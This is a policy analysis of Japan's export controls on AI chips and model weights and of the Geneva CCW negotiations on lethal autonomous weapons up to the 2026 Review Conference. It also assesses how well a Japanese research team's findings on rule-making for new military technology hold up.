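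Japan's licensing system places almost no restriction on releasing open weights. Its exemption for making technology public is so broad that, as CISTEC points out, even publishing instructions for an atomic bomb formally falls outside export control, unless the author publishes them to reach a particular person. Criminal law may not help much either. CISTEC cites the case of the developer of Winny, a file-sharing program, who was charged with aiding copyright infringement. The Supreme Court acquitted him, partly because the software was neutral and he could not easily have foreseen its misuse. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model could make the same defence. CISTEC wants the government to consider what it could do about the publication of truly dangerous technology, but leaves open whether export control is the right way to do so.

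Sato devised his 2014 scheme for weapons, so extending it to these parts of AI is an inference, not his own argument. His rule on diffusion gives fairly clear results for them.

| Part of AI | How far it has spread | What the scheme would favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Few suppliers | Control regime | Smuggling and rented computing |
| Closed weights | Held by a few developers | Control regime | Theft, and rivals that publish similar models |
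| Open weights | Available to anyone | Treaty or code of conduct on use | No means of recalling copies |

The rule on destructiveness works less well. If AI is an enabler, as Sato argued in 2018, a chip or a model has no fixed destructive power of its own. The same model might sort hospital records or military targets. Officials would have to rate the weapon or operation it supports, and they may not know what that is when they decide on a licence.

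The scheme also assumes that a state can tell roughly how far something has spread, which doesn't hold for weights. Enrichment equipment spreads slowly because each new owner has to buy or build it. If someone leaks a closed model, it can go from one owner to thousands in a day, and a control regime would then have nothing left to protect. Chips are therefore a better target for control. Closed weights should still get strict protection, but governments would be unwise to rely on them staying closed, and need rules on military use whether or not they do.

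### Japan's alternatives to a list

Japan has since tried two answers to Sato's last question. Both developed from an April 2024 report by METI's advisory committee, which found that controlling exports by technical performance had reached its limits. Military drones contained ordinary electronic parts, and technology that was far from the most advanced could now affect the course of a war. But the committee thought it unrealistic to require licenses for every dual-use product, and wanted METI to concentrate on risky transactions.

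One result was the wider catch-all control that took effect on 9 October 2025. Under the old notice-only rule for conventional weapons, a company that consulted METI about a doubtful customer might receive a notice and have to apply for a licence, while a competitor that kept quiet could carry on selling. The committee therefore wanted exporters to act on what they knew, and wanted the government to help by giving them information about suspect buyers and a list of warning signs.

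This is an improvement for chips below the list's thresholds, but it still relies on what the exporter knows at the time of sale. A chip bought for a university may end up in a weapons programme two years later, and an honest exporter would have had no reason to apply for a licence. Companies also had little time to prepare, because METI published its answers to common questions on 25 September, only two weeks before the rule took effect. CISTEC then surveyed 199 members of its working groups on how they were coping, and 121 replied. It passed their concerns to METI and expects more questions.

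The other result, a dialogue scheme between government and industry, deals with what happens after a transfer. A government can tighten exports of a product when it learns of a military use, but it can't take back knowledge. According to CISTEC, rules that METI issued in October 2024 require a company to report certain technology transfers before it signs the contract. The rules cover transfers that let someone abroad manufacture a product, for instance through a joint venture or a subsidiary, and exempt countries with strict controls of their own. The report is about one page long. METI and the company then discuss the risk, and METI may offer information about the partner, suggest changes to the terms or look for financial support. METI aims to decide within 30 days. If it still has doubts or wants to attach conditions, it can require the company to apply for a licence.

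The scheme began with ten technologies, none of them AI. They include ceramic capacitors, carbon fibre, electron microscopes and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in making chips. METI chose technologies that other countries want and in which Japan is dominant or indispensable, so the list reflects Japan's industrial strengths more than military importance. METI can add to the list. A similar duty to report before signing a contract could work for an AI developer that planned to give its weights to a foreign partner, but not for one that published them, because publication involves no contract.

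Both measures leave in place the old system, which CISTEC has long criticised. Its main complaint is that Japanese exporters spend too much effort classifying products and too little checking who will use them. It wants a single list of suspect users that companies would consult for both listed and unlisted goods. This would suit AI better than adding entries to a control list, because officials can often judge the danger better from who the user is than from the software. But checking people is also difficult, because the rules on passing technology to people in Japan may require a company to know an employee's nationality and foreign income, while labour guidance discourages employers from asking about nationality when hiring. CISTEC wants a clear legal basis for such questions.

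CISTEC also wants changes to the list. Japan arranges its entries by the regime that agreed on them, while most countries arrange them by type of product, and nearly a fifth of the items appear in more than one place. New entries need a cabinet order, so Japan regularly applies regime decisions later than the United States and the EU. Some recent additions come from agreements among like-minded states that remain secret, so exporters cannot check whether Japan's version is stricter than its partners'. CISTEC would also prefer a separate export control law to one built around foreign exchange. In March 2026 it reported that it had set up a working group, with METI taking part, to discuss the list's arrangement and the definition of weapons, and that the talks would continue into the following year.

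## The 2017–2020 study: why states delay rules on new military technology

Export licences affect who gets a weapon but not how its owner uses it. Sato's 2014 scheme left the question of use to international rules, at least for unmanned weapons. From April 2017 to March 2020, he led a study of how states make such rules for new technology. A government research grant paid for the study, which had direct costs of 10.1 million yen. His co-investigators were Junichi Akashi, Yasuhito Fukui, Kousuke Saito and Hiroyuki Matsumura, from four other Japanese universities.

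### Research from inside the talks

The team asked how states bring emerging technology into their security policies and how this changes international norms, the shared expectations about how states should behave. It studied unmanned weapons, the technology dispute between the United States and China, and the tracking of people who cross borders. In their final report of June 2020, the researchers explain that they did not try to rate technologies in advance, which Sato's 2014 scheme requires. They thought the effects of new technology were too unpredictable for that, so they followed how people working in security saw it and how those views changed.

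Some members of the team joined the CCW talks as government experts, others as researchers on the side of civil society. The team also interviewed officials and experts about American technology policy and export control, and collected documents, many of them online because books and journals were published too slowly. The researchers admit that people who take part in a debate may put their own case first and fail to judge the debate objectively. They tried to correct for this by observing the debate from several sides and noting where perceptions differed. That probably helped, but all of them were still judging a process they were trying to influence. The final report quotes no interviews and lists no publications, so readers have to take most of the findings on trust.

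According to Akimoto (2019), in *International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)*, Sato attended the first informal CCW meeting on LAWS in May 2014 as an arms control expert, with Japan's disarmament ambassador and officials from the foreign, defence and trade ministries. The Diplomat's *Clash of Killer Robots?* reports that he also attended the April 2018 meeting of the group of governmental experts, which had taken over the talks the year before. In his 2015 outline on CISTEC's site, he noted wide opposition to turning unmanned technology into weapons and attributed it to fear of what the technology might one day do.

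### What the team found

The team found that the people who debate conventional weapons form a fairly stable network and have worked together on humanitarian questions since the campaign against landmines in the early 1990s. They first decide what kind of thing a new technology is, which is partly a philosophical question. They then consider its effect on the strategic environment and arrive at a fairly predictable range of options. With LAWS, this kept the debate within international humanitarian law, the rules of armed conflict that protect civilians and forbid excessive harm. Such a network keeps the debate stable but copes badly with a change of paradigm. The report gives no example, but a plausible one is AI that changes how a whole army plans and fights, since diplomats can't treat it as one more weapon to restrict.

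Two camps then compete over the rules. One wants to fit new technology into existing law, while the other values its military potential and wants rules that can change with the strategic situation. As relations between the United States and China worsened and Russia joined what looked like an arms race, governments became more aware of how much they might need the technology, and rule-making slowed. Many states saw advantages in securing a military lead before building a comprehensive system of rules.

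The team also reports that developed countries supported an "IAEA" or "NPT" for new technology and that developing countries disliked the idea. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programmes, and the NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement for military AI could let the leading states keep what they had built while inspectors checked everyone else. Sato's 2014 scheme favoured keeping such a gap between states for highly destructive weapons, but his team's finding suggests that less advanced states would be hard to persuade.

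Because most new technology is dual-use, the scope of regulation keeps widening. The team's examples come from surveillance. Border monitoring now yields more information than expected, and China and South Korea showed during the COVID-19 pandemic how effective combining personal data could be. Large internet companies can collect more of this data than governments can, so governments need their cooperation in deciding what to regulate and how.

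The last finding is that when states should be turning norms into institutions, they tend to fall back on norms of their own, even though the researchers saw no great difference between the humanitarian values the states professed. The researchers call this a puzzle and don't solve it, but they observe that states start competing before there is any actual contest. They want someone to work out how to ease the rivalry.

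In the official summary, *Impact of Science and Technology Innovation on International Security Environment*, Sato (2021) concludes that existing norms frame a problem more than they bind anyone, and that states amend them gradually with the consequences in mind. A policy that considers only how to develop a technology and use it militarily will therefore conflict with how states make rules. Policy should start from norms and intended results. For an autonomous drone, this might mean deciding that a commander must be able to answer for every attack before deciding which functions to build.

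This is sensible advice for one government, but states may want different results, and a government that delays a treaty until it has a military lead is also thinking about consequences.

### The Geneva talks up to 2026

The talks have produced a good deal of agreement on principles. *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介*, by the lawyer 有本 (2025), describes the guiding principles that CCW members approved in 2019. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. States developing or buying such weapons should also consider the risk of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring them, a principle related to Sato's other subject, export control. In 2023 the expert group added that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a system can attack and how long, where and on what scale it operates.

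CCW members then told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes LAWS in much the usual way, but excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. It also calls for a responsible human chain of command, means of stopping the weapon where feasible, and precautions against biased data and excessive trust in machines.

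The Review Conference in Geneva that November had to decide what to do with these elements. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) describes the rival plans and the result.

| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol to the CCW | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
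| Compromise proposal | A new protocol to the CCW | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that early in the week a clear majority supported a protocol by 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He says the majority gave way step by step during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts, and then simply an instrument. At about two in the morning, the text still had states negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, the phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

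The expert group will meet again in March and in August and September 2027. In its 2028 report, which it must agree on by consensus, the group has to recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but conceded that people could also take a more pessimistic view of it. The outcome at least goes further than the 2023 mandate, since the group now has to write the instrument itself.

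The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and its votes have gone very differently. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for a report on LAWS. Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament lists the G7 among the supporters and Russia and India among the opponents. On 29 October 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

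### How well the findings hold up

The team found that humanitarian law dominated the debate, and it still does. Fukui's *自立型致死性兵器システム(LAWS)を巡る国際的規制の現状と課題* lists it first in summarizing the group's 2018 principles, and it is the basis of the 2026 mandate. A drawback of this focus is that software that recommends targets for an officer to approve appears to fall outside the group's description of LAWS, although Sato's view of AI as an enabler suggests that armies will use such software widely.

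The expert network is less clearly to blame. The CCW is a humanitarian law treaty, so almost any group that met there would have discussed the subject in terms of humanitarian law. Governments decided the outcome in November 2026, and the experts' habits seem to have mattered little.

The finding about military advantage fits the leading powers best. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing these weapons. The American government gave other reasons in its working paper. It argued that states could update a non-binding instrument as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. These arguments match the team's description of the camp that wants flexible rules. They don't show that Washington plans to accept a comprehensive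 system once it has a secure lead, though a government with such a plan would be unlikely to announce it.

The team's view that many states prefer to wait was either wrong or is now out of date. Most states now want negotiations. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gives the group's count midway through the Review Conference. Delay continues because the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block negotiations. The team's explanation therefore needs to include the consensus rule as well as states' motives.

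The supposed split between rich and poor states also did not appear in 2026. Austria and Belgium made their proposal together with Brazil and Panama, and the Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, also called for binding rules. This doesn't quite refute the team's view, because a protocol that restricts every state is very different from the NPT, which lets some states keep the nuclear weapons it forbids to others.

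CCW protocols bind only the states that join them. Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out, so its resistance to the word "negotiate" suggests that it expected a protocol to affect even states that didn't join. Other states might use the protocol to judge Russia's conduct or to put pressure on its suppliers. States may therefore have reason to block even norms that only "frame" a problem.

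The scope of regulation has widened mostly outside the CCW, where commitments are weaker. 有本 discusses the Responsible AI in the Military Domain initiative (REAIM), which includes participants from outside government, and an American political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Both cover military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons, but neither creates legal obligations. Inside the CCW, the subject has stayed fairly narrow, partly because governments want to protect civilian technology.

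There is good evidence that states fall back on national norms. They agree that humanitarian law applies and that a machine cannot take over human responsibility, but they leave much of the practical work to each government. For example, each state chooses its own procedure for the legal review of a new weapon. However, the failure of similar values to produce common rules may be less puzzling than it seems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted that the expert group had agreed on general principles of humanitarian law but not on what to prohibit or restrict. States' values look alike when stated as general principles, and the differences appear once someone proposes to ban a particular weapon.

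### Japan's "effective rules"

Japan's position shows that a state can want strict limits without wanting a treaty. In a May 2024 working paper, Japan (2024) repeated that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and said no state should be allowed to develop or use them. It also wanted limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of other autonomous systems. It said the talks should produce "effective rules", which did not need to be legally binding, and suggested codes of conduct, guidelines, shared good practice and political declarations.

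Japan's approach partly resembles the team's advice to start from results. Japan asks which functions would make a weapon impossible to use lawfully, and thinks states can work on this without an agreed definition of LAWS. It wants states to regulate weapon systems rather than the underlying technologies, because it fears that regulating the technologies would discourage civilian innovation. It also wants to discuss responsible military AI separately from LAWS, since armies use AI lawfully for many other purposes, including decision support.

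The government took this position even though, as Akimoto found, members of both ruling and opposition parties supported prohibiting or regulating LAWS. In 2017 Kuniko Inoguchi, a ruling-party politician and former disarmament ambassador, proposed a sixth CCW protocol to ban them. The government worried that a treaty could hold back AI for national defence.

Japan wants rules made by consensus in the CCW because it believes their effectiveness depends on the participation of states with advanced technology. Japan (2025) repeated this in a paper for that November's annual meeting of CCW members, which skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Japan's view has a reasonable security basis, since a treaty without Russia, North Korea, China and the United States would, as 日本時事新聞 notes, bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. But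 consensus also lets those neighbours decide how strict the rules can be, so a rule that Russia accepts may do little to restrain it.

### The case for a treaty now

Supporters of a treaty argue that waiting has become more dangerous because the weapons are already in use. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes how a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, two years earlier, probably the first such deaths. He also cites the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. These incidents weaken the argument that the technology is too uncertain to regulate. Activists accept that armies have not yet deployed such drones widely, but see this as a reason to act before they do.

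The legal argument is that existing law governs human decisions, while a machine-learning system may respond to its surroundings in ways nobody can understand. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest. According to the ICRC, the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support in the expert group, but the final text did not include it. Human Rights Watch (2019) asked for prohibitions and a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The American reply is that existing law is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. That may be true of some systems, but it is a weak argument against banning those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

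The harder question is where to negotiate, and Løvold thinks states serious about the problem must now do so outside the CCW. The landmine campaign did this in the 1990s, and its supporters concluded a ban in 1997 that the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Japan did join, so it has accepted a humanitarian treaty without the major powers before, and by its own account it held the presidency of the treaty's members in November 2025. But the treaty's recent history is also a reason for Japan to be cautious. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it because they wanted the option of using mines against Russia, a neighbour that had never given them up.
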